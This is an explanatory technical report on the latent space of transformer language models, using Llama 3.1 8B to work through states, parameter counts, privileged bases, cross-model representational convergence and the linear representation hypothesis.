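# The Latent Space of Large Language Models and How Much of It a Model Can Reach

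## What the latent space of a language model is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each word or word-piece is to come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. To compute these likelihoods, it uses long lists of numbers, and the model's latent space is the space of all the values these lists could take. "Latent" means hidden, and a chatbot's user sees only the words that go in and come out, not these numbers.

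Nearly all large language models are transformers, and everything below concerns transformers. To process even a short sentence, a transformer computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers that don't appear in its output, far more than anyone would need to write the sentence down. This surplus has encouraged the idea that a model contains much more than its output shows, and that it reaches only part of its latent space without outside intervention. The idea may well be right, but nobody can test it without first defining the latent space, what counts as a part of it, and what it means for a model to reach that part.

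### One sentence through a transformer

The running example is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released on July 23, 2024, according to the model's page, *Llama 3.1 8B*. Developers have released far stronger models since, but this one is convenient because its dimensions are public and it is fairly small, with about eight billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use.

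Suppose a language model receives the unfinished sentence "The capital of Massachusetts is". A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. If each of the five words here becomes one token, there are six tokens in total, because the software adds a special start token at the front. At this stage, each token is only a whole number, its index in the vocabulary.

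The model then looks up each index in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of 4,096 numbers called the token's embedding vector. These numbers locate a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. The number of dimensions is the model's width, written *d*. Because the table has a single row for "capital", the word enters the model with the same vector whether it means a city, money or an upper-case letter.

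Supplying the context is the work of 32 layers stacked one on another, which many authors call blocks. Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so that "capital" can take on something from "Massachusetts" only at positions where both have already appeared. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. A normalisation step rescales the vector before each part. What the weights in these parts compute is a longer story. For the geometry, the important thing is that each part adds its result to the vector that was already there. With the normalisation left out, the update at position *i* is:

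aᵢ = xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = aᵢ + MLP(aᵢ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this view of a transformer its standard form. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. As the notes *Residual Stream & Directions* explain, the vector at any depth is the sum of everything written into it so far, beginning with the embedding. In this report, a state is that sum at one token position at the end of one layer. Other papers use "hidden state" or "activation", but they do not all measure at the same place. For instance, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts) captures six vectors per layer, including the separate outputs of attention and of the MLP before they are added to the residual stream.

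The formula also shows that attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so text after "Massachusetts" doesn't change the state at "Massachusetts". Each state is therefore a function of the weights and the text so far. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, nothing is random until the model chooses a word.

That happens at the top of the stack. The state at the last position goes through a final normalisation and then through the unembedding, a matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, as Hasgeek's *Decoding Llama3* outlines in its tour of the code. With zᵢ for the logit of token *i* and *T* for a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is:

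pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

To see the effect of the temperature *T*, suppose "Boston" has a logit of 4, "a" has 2 and "the" has 1, and all other tokens have logits too low to matter. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The probability of "Boston" rises to 98 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 63 percent at temperature 2. The program either samples one token according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. It then appends the token to the text and runs the whole computation for the new position. *Transformer Teardown* follows Llama 3.1 through a similar question about the capital of Massachusetts, chosen so that the first generated token should be "Boston". It describes text generation as nothing more than this prediction step in a loop.

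The exponential function is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token has some probability at every step, however absurd it would be. Many samplers exclude the least likely tokens, but that is the operator's choice. Asking whether a model could write a given text is therefore nearly always uninformative, and it is more useful to ask how probable the text is.

### Three uses of the phrase

Strictly speaking, the latent space at a layer is the vector space ℝᵈ in which each possible state at that layer is a point. For Llama 3.1 8B, this space has 4,096 dimensions. The model has 32 such spaces, one per layer, all with the same number of dimensions because the width of the residual stream is constant. For most purposes they are still different spaces, because the same 4,096 numbers affect the output differently after layer 5, when 27 layers have yet to act on them, than after layer 30.

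In a wider sense, the latent space includes all layers and positions together. *The Latent Space*, an April 2026 survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues, defines the latent space of a language model as "the family of hidden-state spaces" in which the model represents features of its input. In their account, a text maps to a trajectory through this family, and the model projects the states back into words at the end. The trajectory of the Massachusetts sentence consists of 192 states, one for each of six positions at each of 32 layers. It runs upward through the layers at each position and sideways from one position to the next. One can also treat all 192 states as a single point in a much larger joint space, with 4,096 dimensions for each state. Yu and colleagues also use the strict sense in their table of notation, where "latent space" means a single ℝᵈ.

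"Latent space" is also used loosely to mean more or less everything the model could say or be, including every poem it might write and every character it might play. The 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond* comes close to this use. It lists "semantic space", "embedding space", "activation space" and several other terms as near-synonyms, then applies the idea to protein folding, weather forecasting and stores of knowledge outside the model. That breadth suits an essay about deep learning in general, but it is too loose for measurement. A poem is a sequence of tokens, and a character is a tendency that shows across many texts, so neither is a point in ℝᵈ. States and words also don't match one to one, because different states can lead to the same next word and sampling can produce different words from the same state. A claim about everything a model could be can't be tested until it is restated as a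 claim about states or output texts. From here on, this report uses "latent space" in the strict sense, or in the wide sense when discussing a whole text.

Tokens are discrete, so nothing in the vocabulary lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", but their embedding vectors have a midpoint and infinitely many other points between them. As Yu and colleagues point out, tokens are readable but lossy, because a model that puts its state into words must force a continuous quantity through a finite vocabulary. They describe latent states as continuous and richer in information, though people cannot read them. Much of their survey concerns systems that condition their output on an extra latent vector as well as on text. An ordinary model receives only text, so although its states lie in a continuous space, it can reach only separate points in that space, and finitely many of them for any maximum length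 of text. This is clearest at the input to the first layer, where an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B can start a position only from one of the 128,256 rows of its embedding table. The midpoint between "cat" and "dog" is a vector in that space, but no token produces it unless a row of the table happens to coincide with it.

In image generation, "latent space" means something different. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes the codes towards a simple known distribution, usually a bell curve in each dimension, so that a user can later draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a plausible new image. Many image generators work in a compressed space of this kind. According to Yu and colleagues, the space is fairly smooth, meaning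 that codes on a straight line between the codes of two images also decode into coherent images.

A language model's latent space does not, by default, have the structure of a VAE's. Training rewards prediction of the next token and, as Yu and colleagues note, places no explicit constraint on the geometry of the states. Nobody designed the space for random sampling. The remaining layers can compute logits from a random vector in ℝ⁴⁰⁹⁶, but there is no reason to expect that vector to resemble the state of any text. A VAE also compresses its data, while a transformer greatly expands it. The idea that every point in a latent space corresponds to a finished work therefore comes from a different kind of model.

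### The size of the space

The sizes below belong to Llama 3.1 8B. The last four rows follow from the others by arithmetic.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 32 |
| Width (numbers in one state) | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |
| Longest input | 131,072 tokens |
| Storage per number | 16 bits |
| Bits needed to name one token | about 17 |
| Bits in one state | 65,536 |
| State values for one token, all layers | 131,072 |
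| State values for ten tokens, all layers | 1,310,720 |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the vocabulary size as a round 128,000 tokens. The figure is 128,256 in a configuration file for a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and in the parameter list for the chat-tuned version in the walk-through *IMPLEMENTING LLAMA MODEL ARCHITECTURE*. A reply in HV-Khurdula's thread *tokenizer.vocab_size is 128000, however len(tokenizer) is 128256* explains that, in a related model, the larger number includes 256 special tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a text. The embedding table has 128,256 rows. The configuration file specifies that the embedding table and the unembedding are separate matrices. Each has 128,256 times 4,096 entries, about 525 million, so together they make up roughly an eighth of the model's parameters.

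The figure of 17 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 128,256, rounded from 16.97. It is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one token when all are equally likely. Ordinary prose carries much less per token because much of it is predictable. In the example above, "Boston" has a probability of 84 percent, so it carries only a quarter of a bit. A state has 4,096 numbers, and the sample code on Meta's page loads the model in a format that uses 16 bits for each, or 65,536 bits in total. This format can therefore store at most 2 to the power of 65,536 different states at one position and layer, a number with 19,729 digits.

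The gap between 17 and 65,536 bits is a difference in capacity, not in the amount of information carried. The text up to a given position determines the state there, so the tenth position can have no more possible states than there are ten-token texts, about 2 to the power of 170. A state there can therefore carry at most about 170 bits of information about the text that produced it.

The effect of longer texts depends on which sense of "latent space" is meant. At a single position and layer, there are as many possible texts as possible states once texts reach about 3,860 tokens, the length of a longish article, and the model accepts inputs more than thirty times as long. Counting alone therefore does not rule out that some text exists for every storable state at one position, but it gives no reason to believe it either, because that depends on the weights. For whole trajectories, there are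 always far fewer possible texts than possible trajectories. Each further token adds 17 bits of choice but 32 new states, which together can hold about 2.1 million bits, so texts can reach only a minute share of the joint space, and that share shrinks with every token. In this sense, arithmetic alone shows that any transformer of ordinary proportions reaches only a tiny part of its latent space, but this is not evidence about minds, hidden knowledge or wasted capacity. The claims worth examining are about single layers, or about states that would mean something if the model reached them.

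### Patterns, regions and four sets of states

Three everyday words need fixed meanings before those claims can be precise. The word "pattern" rests on a hypothesis about how states store information. ICLR Blogposts summarise it under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a property of the text, such as past tense or a positive tone, along one direction in the latent space, and a state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

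x ≈ s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

where each *e* is a feature direction and each *s* is how strongly that property is present. A pattern is either one feature direction or a particular mixture of them. A count of directions and a count of mixtures come out wildly different, so any number of patterns has to come with a statement of which it counts. The hypothesis is an approximation, too. Researchers have found features that do not fit on a single line.

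A region is a set of states at one layer that meet a measurable condition. For example, a region could be all states after layer 20 that lie within a certain distance of the states of French text, or all those whose component along one feature direction exceeds a threshold. A region doesn't need a name or a simple border, but its layer must be stated. Drawings of regions can mislead, since a flat picture omits nearly all of the latent space's dimensions.

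Whether a point is reachable depends on the means allowed and on how close the model must get. A model may never reach a point exactly, yet come so close that no later layer would produce a noticeably different output. Where this difference matters, we specify whether a result concerns reaching the point exactly or getting within some distance of it.

Specifying how a state is reached lets us distinguish four sets of states. We introduce this division for clarity, and the terms "prompt-reachable" and "self-reachable" are our own and are unlikely to appear in other work.

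The largest set contains every list of 4,096 numbers that the format can store, and each list is a state. This set matters in practice because researchers with access to a model's internals can change its states directly. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the model's states as it runs, and the later layers continue from the altered state. This can put the model in states that no input text would produce.

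A state is prompt-reachable if at least one text input produces it in the unmodified model. Any sequence of tokens counts as text, including gibberish that no person would type and no search would be likely to find. This makes the set of prompt-reachable states broad and hard to map.

Self-reachable states are those that the model reaches with non-negligible probability by continuing its own text, with no outside words, changed weights or edited states. This probability depends on the temperature, the length of the run and the starting point, which may be the start token alone or a given opening. What is likely after a fairy-tale opening is unlikely after a tax form. The probability condition cannot apply to one exact long text, because even if each token had an 84 percent chance, a particular run of a hundred tokens would come up about three times in a hundred million tries. The sensible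 test is whether the run is likely to enter a small region around the state. An ordinary conversation does not meet the definition, because the user keeps supplying words from outside.

Any text the model writes could also be entered as a prompt, and the same tokens produce the same states. Every self-reachable state is therefore prompt-reachable, and every prompt-reachable state belongs to the full set. The arithmetic above determines how much smaller each set is than the next only for whole trajectories; otherwise, this is an empirical question.

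The last set consists of the states that the model can report or control on request. The model can report a state if it describes it correctly when asked what is going on inside it. It can control a state if it can bring it about when asked, for example by keeping a certain topic in mind while copying out an unrelated sentence. This set is not contained in the earlier nested sets, because reaching a state and describing it correctly are separate abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model may pass through a state thousands of times a day without being able to describe it accurately. An experimenter may also use steering to force a state that no prompt produces, and the model might still describe it correctly.

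## How the parameters define the space

People usually give a language model's size as its number of parameters, which is different from the number of dimensions in its space. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters, but its space has 4,096 dimensions, a width its designers chose before training. Training then set the values of the parameters, which determine where in that space each text lands. These positions are the model's states, and the program computes them anew for every text.

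The parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, written as one long list, are a single point in an eight-billion-dimensional parameter space. Every other point in that space is a model of the same shape with its own map from texts to states. Training moves the model through parameter space step by step, without adding dimensions to the latent space.

### Counting to eight billion

Nearly all the parameters are in matrices, and the number of parameters in a matrix is its number of rows times its number of columns. Counting them requires the figures in the earlier table, the inner width of each MLP, and the shapes of the attention matrices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the inner width as 14,336. The attention shapes follow from the model's 32 attention heads and eight key/value heads, which are described below.

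| Part | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525 million |
| Attention, 32 layers | per layer, two of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,342 million |
| MLPs, 32 layers | per layer, three of 4,096 × 14,336 | 5,637 million |
| Normalisation | 65 lists of 4,096 numbers | 0.3 million |
| Unembedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525 million |
| Total | | about 8,030 million |

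The MLPs contain 70 percent of the model's parameters. If Meta had doubled their inner width, the model would have about 13.7 billion parameters, but its states would still be lists of 4,096 numbers.

This makes the residual stream a bottleneck. Each MLP has 14,336 inner numbers, called neurons. By the middle of the model, the 229,376 neurons in the first 16 layers have added their results to a vector of only 4,096 numbers, and the neurons in the other 16 layers depend on that vector. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expect them to be in very high demand.

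### Inside one layer

The 2021 paper behind the residual-stream account studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In its terms, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's state by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result back. Later layers can use that result unless another component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this, which frees room for other information.

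Before attention or the MLP reads a state, normalisation rescales a copy of it:

norm(x)ₖ = gₖ xₖ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

The numbers gₖ, one per dimension, are parameters. If they all equal 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). The layer's output therefore depends on a state's direction and hardly at all on its length, though the stream keeps the original vector.

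Attention comes next. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads working side by side. With x now standing for the normalised states, one head computes:

query qᵢ = Q xᵢ, key kⱼ = K xⱼ, value vⱼ = V xⱼ

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √128) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √128), with j and m running over positions 1 to i

output at i = O (αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ)

Each query, key and value consists of 128 numbers. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the query at position *i* fits the key at position *j*, and softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. At the last word of "The capital of Massachusetts is", a head might give "Massachusetts" a share of 0.7 and divide the rest among the other positions. Its output would then be mostly a transformed copy of what the state at "Massachusetts" contained. The matrices Q and K determine which positions a head reads from, while V and O determine what it copies,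 and Elhage and colleagues stress that these two choices are entirely separable. To save memory, each group of four heads in Llama uses the same keys and values. Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, which is how word order enters the computation.

The MLP is a sum over 14,336 neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … , where aₖ = (uₖ·x) × s(hₖ·x) and s(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

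Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 parameters. The function s is close to zero when hₖ·x is strongly negative and close to hₖ·x when it is strongly positive, so hₖ acts as a detector for one direction in the latent space. When the state points in that direction, the neuron adds a multiple of wₖ to the stream, and uₖ affects the size and sign of that multiple. For example, a neuron could detect a question about the capital of Massachusetts and add a direction that raises the logit of "Boston", although a real model probably spreads such a fact over many neurons. According to *Residual Stream & Directions*, factual associations seem to be stored largely in the MLPs.

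### Six prompts on a plane

A model with two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Its vocabulary has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and prompts have one or two tokens. Its only layer gives equal attention to every position, and it has no MLP and no normalisation. Instead of rotating anything, it adds a position vector p, which is (0, 0) at position 1 and (0.2, 0) at position 2. The state at the end of a prompt is

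state = last token's vector + p + W × (mean of the prompt's token vectors)

where W has the rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), so that it turns any vector (a, b) into (b, 0.5a).

For the prompt AB, the last token contributes (0, 1) and the position (0.2, 0). The mean of A and B is (0.5, 0.5), which W turns into (0.5, 0.25). The sum of these three vectors is (0.7, 1.25). The table gives this sum for all six prompts and shows how it changes when the entry 0.5 in W takes two other values.

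| Prompt | Entry = 0.5 | Entry = 0.6 | Entry = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| AA | (1.2, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 1) |
| AB | (0.7, 1.25) | (0.7, 1.3) | (0.7, 1.5) |
| BA | (1.7, 0.25) | (1.7, 0.3) | (1.7, 0.5) |
| BB | (1.2, 1) | (1.2, 1) | (1.2, 1) |

The space is a two-dimensional plane in every column, but the map depends on twelve parameters: four in the token vectors, four in the position vectors and four in W. Changing one of these parameters by a tenth moves all four prompts that contain A and leaves B and BB in place. When that parameter reaches 1, A and B map to the same point, as do AA and BB. No later layer could then distinguish A from B or AA from BB, because it would receive identical numbers for both. Whether real transformers have such collisions, and what steering would add to the six points, depend on which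 states a prompt can produce.

### How training shapes the map

Training changes parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Let the first coordinate of the toy state serve as the logit of A and the second as the logit of B. After the prompt A, with the state at (1, 0.5), the toy model gives B a probability of 38 percent. Suppose the training text continues with B. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, here −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. The slope of this error with respect to the entry 0.5 is the probability of B minus 1, or −0.62, so the error falls as the entry rises. A step of 0.16 times the slope takes the entry to 0.6, and the probability of B goes up to 40 percent. (Real training would adjust the other eleven parameters at the same time.)

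That single example also moved AA, AB and BA, which were not in it. Each training text changes parameters that thousands of other texts depend on, so the finished map is a compromise among all of them. Texts with the same likely continuation tend to end up with states that have similar effects on the logits. For example, "The capital of Massachusetts is" and "The largest city in Massachusetts is" should both produce a high logit for "Boston". Differences between texts can remain in the states even when they don't matter for prediction, because the error doesn't penalise them directly.

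Elhage and colleagues describe an even simpler case, a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so at best it can approximate how often each token follows each other token in the training text. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". For Llama's vocabulary, a complete table of such pairs would have 16.4 billion entries. The embedding and unembedding together have 1.05 billion parameters, so their product could only approximate this table.

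The same arithmetic shows that the parameters can't store a list of texts and their states. There are twice as many two-token texts as there are parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, and each text's state would take 4,096 numbers to store. A region is therefore in the weights only as a disposition to respond in a certain way to certain inputs, as fragility is in a glass that nobody has dropped. In the toy model, the region where the second coordinate exceeds 0.8 contains exactly the prompts that end in B. No parameter represents this region, but raising the entry in W from 0.5 to 0.9 brings the prompts A and AA into it too. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes regions in the same indirect way.

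Some parts of a transformer are closer to storage, such as the rows of the embedding table, or an MLP neuron, which detects a pattern and adds a vector. But a state in a late layer depends on a long chain of such parts, so the only way to find out which state a text produces is to run the model on it.

### Why the axes are largely arbitrary

In theory, none of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B state has a particular meaning. Suppose we rotate every state about the origin and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. All the dot products stay the same, so the model's output does too, but the coordinates have different values. In the toy model, a quarter turn moves the state of A from (1, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1). The logit of A is then the second coordinate and the logit of B is minus the first, so the probabilities don't change. Normalisation doesn't interfere, because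 rotation preserves length and we can merge the parameters gₖ into the neighbouring matrices beforehand. There are about 8.4 million independent ways to rotate a 4,096-dimensional space, so Llama 3.1 8B belongs to a very large family of models that have different weights but behave identically, apart from rounding.

The axes of trained models are nonetheless somewhat special. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. A feature direction chosen at random in *d* dimensions would have only about 1/√d of its length on each coordinate, so such extremes should be very rare. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They counted values above 6 or below −6 as outliers and found them in 20 to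 60 of a typical layer's coordinates.

A more general test used kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the numbers in a state should resemble a bell curve if features point in random directions. The measured values were far above 3. After a random rotation of the same states, they were almost exactly 3, so the extremes came from the original axes rather than the overall shape of the cloud of points.

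They then tested possible causes one by one. The outliers remained when they used a form of normalisation that treats all directions alike. Rotating the finished model barely affected its accuracy, which counts against the idea that rounding errors favour the axes. In the most informative experiment, they built rotations into training, so that the layers computed in one set of axes and the residual stream used another. The model learned just as well, and the outliers appeared in the axes of the computation but not in those of the stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished, again with no loss of performance. The main remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each parameter by that parameter's own recent history. They did not claim to have settled the question.

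Later work strengthens the suspicion. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the error without rescaling individual parameters. Rotating a network's parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the model SGD produces, but it does change the one Adam produces. *S2D* (2026) summarises experiments in which the kurtosis of models trained with Adam rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value, while that of models trained with SGD stayed much lower. But the quality of Adam's solutions doesn't seem to depend on which particular axes are used. In a small fitting problem in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), reordering the axes or flipping their signs had no effect. A general rotation changed the matrix Adam found by about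 a third of its size, but made no systematic difference to the quality of the solution over twelve trials.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and followed single coordinates from one sublayer to the next. Correlations between successive sublayers were above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose from there, which they found surprising because the axes should be arbitrary. These correlations are weaker evidence for special axes than they appear, because each sublayer adds its output to the existing vector. If the addition is modest, the component along any fixed direction, including a randomly chosen one, will stay close to its previous value.

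A single coordinate is therefore a poor place to start searching for unused parts of the latent space. If a coordinate never exceeds some value, we learn about only one direction out of infinitely many, and the training algorithm partly determined which one.

### Do different models learn the same space?

Two models of the same design could behave identically even if one's states were rotated relative to the other's. Models of different widths can't literally share a space. "The same space" must therefore mean the same after some permitted change of coordinates, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that whether two models share a space has no answer until researchers specify which changes they permit. If they permit any linear map, agreement can become trivial. With 1,024 sample texts and states of width 4,096, a linear map can send any 1,024 linearly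 independent states to any 1,024 target vectors, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the spaces match. If they permit only changes that preserve every distance, models with different widths, tokenizers and training objectives will generally fail the test.

Most studies don't fit a map but test whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main test. A vision model turns 1,024 images from Wikipedia into vectors, and a language model does the same with their captions. For each image and its caption, the test finds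 the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that belong to the same image and caption pairs. With the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, the score is 0.135, so on average 1.35 of the ten neighbours match, compared with 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models score higher.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), lists the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each model and compares the two lists. Wider models get higher CKA scores even when their vectors are unrelated, and deeper models have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the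 pairing of images and captions many times, took a high value *t* from the scores of the shuffled data, and rescaled the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

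Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Ten neighbours are nearly 1% of a collection of 1,024, and in a collection that small the nearest caption may not be close at all. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The upward trend also did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the newest of 55 language models no longer followed the line drawn through the older ones.

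The dispute is still open. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the maximum over all layers can itself erase a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its sign, so they regard convergence of the overall geometry as unsettled. They also attribute the fall on larger collections at least partly to scale, because with more candidates the ten nearest neighbours lie closer and the test becomes stricter. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why agreement between two language models falls so much less under the same change. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement on relations from agreement on distances, and finds agreement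 on relations in the minimum spanning tree too, the shortest network of links that connects all inputs. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88 percent of the shared links only join an input to its nearest neighbour.

How strongly this evidence supports convergence is partly a matter of interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds it compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The weaker claim fits the numbers better, because a score of 0.135 is far above chance but also far from indicating a shared representation.

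Comparing text with text bears more directly on language models, and there the agreement is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families descriptions of images and ranked the distances between descriptions of the same kind of object. The models' rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The test used only descriptions of photographs, though, and similar training data or architecture may account for much of the agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. One likely reason is that even a random transformer gives similar states to texts that share words. High similarity alone therefore doesn't prove that two models have learned the same thing.

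Translation between spaces is a harder test than comparing neighbours. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to convert one model's vectors into another's without training on any text encoded by both. It maps vectors from either model into a common space, and from there into either model's own space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish converted vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. The training error also increases if a vector changes when it is converted to the other model's space and back, or if conversion changes how similar texts are to one another. The paper used text-embedding models, which produce one vector per text for use in search engines, and trained vec2vec on a million short passages for each model.

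On new passages of the same kind, the converted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. The correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 percent of cases. Unconverted vectors gave no correct matches for 14 of the 20 combinations of source and target. The other six combinations involve three models built on the same earlier model, BERT. Their unconverted vectors already matched 99 to 100 percent of the time, so successful conversion between them shows little.

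The result is striking because vec2vec had only the shapes of the two clouds of points to work from. However, it holds for small models with the same training objective, and it does not show that the layer-by-layer states of chatbots correspond in this way. Performance also varied with subject matter. When vec2vec was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers and then tested on hospital records, its rate of correct matches dropped to between 1 and 60 percent for most pairs of models. A region found in one model therefore can't be located in another until someone fits a translation between them, and that translation may fail on texts unlike those used to fit it.

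## How many patterns fit in a space of thousands of dimensions

Each state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If every property of a text needed its own number, a layer could represent 4,096 properties, about one for every 31 tokens in the model's vocabulary. If each property needs only a direction, the limit is much higher, because directions that overlap slightly can still be told apart. That limit depends on how much overlap the later layers can handle without errors and how many properties are present at once.

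### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives exact definitions of three versions of the hypothesis that properties correspond to directions. It defines a concept as anything about a text that can change while the rest stays the same, such as whether the text concerns a man or a woman. Each concept has pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of word y and x the final state, so that the logit of y is the dot product x·g(y).

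In the subspace version, the differences g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and so on are all positive multiples of a single vector v. In the measurement version, a linear function of the state gives the log-odds of the concept's two values. The intervention version holds that adding some vector to the state changes the concept without changing any other concept that can vary independently. The subspace version implies the measurement version, because under softmax the log-odds of two words are the difference of their logits:

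ln(p(queen) / p(king)) = x·g(queen) − x·g(king) = α (x·v)

The positive number α depends on the pair of words, but v is the same for every pair.

None of this determines the angles between directions. Stretching the final states and adjusting the unembedding to match would leave every logit the same, as the rotations in the previous section do, but it would change most angles. Park and colleagues therefore chose a rule for measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that the hypothesis itself doesn't require a way to measure angles, but much of the usual evidence for it does.

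They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an older Meta model. For 26 of them, including country and capital, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. In one intervention, they took the opening "Long live the", which the model was most likely to continue with "king", and added increasing multiples of the male-to-female direction to the model's state. "Queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" dropped out of the top five. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

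*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. The survey proposes fixing the model, the layer, the property, the texts and a permitted error in advance. The claim then fails if no linear readout of the states predicts the property within that error. The separate claim that the model uses the direction fails if changing the state along it doesn't change the output accordingly.

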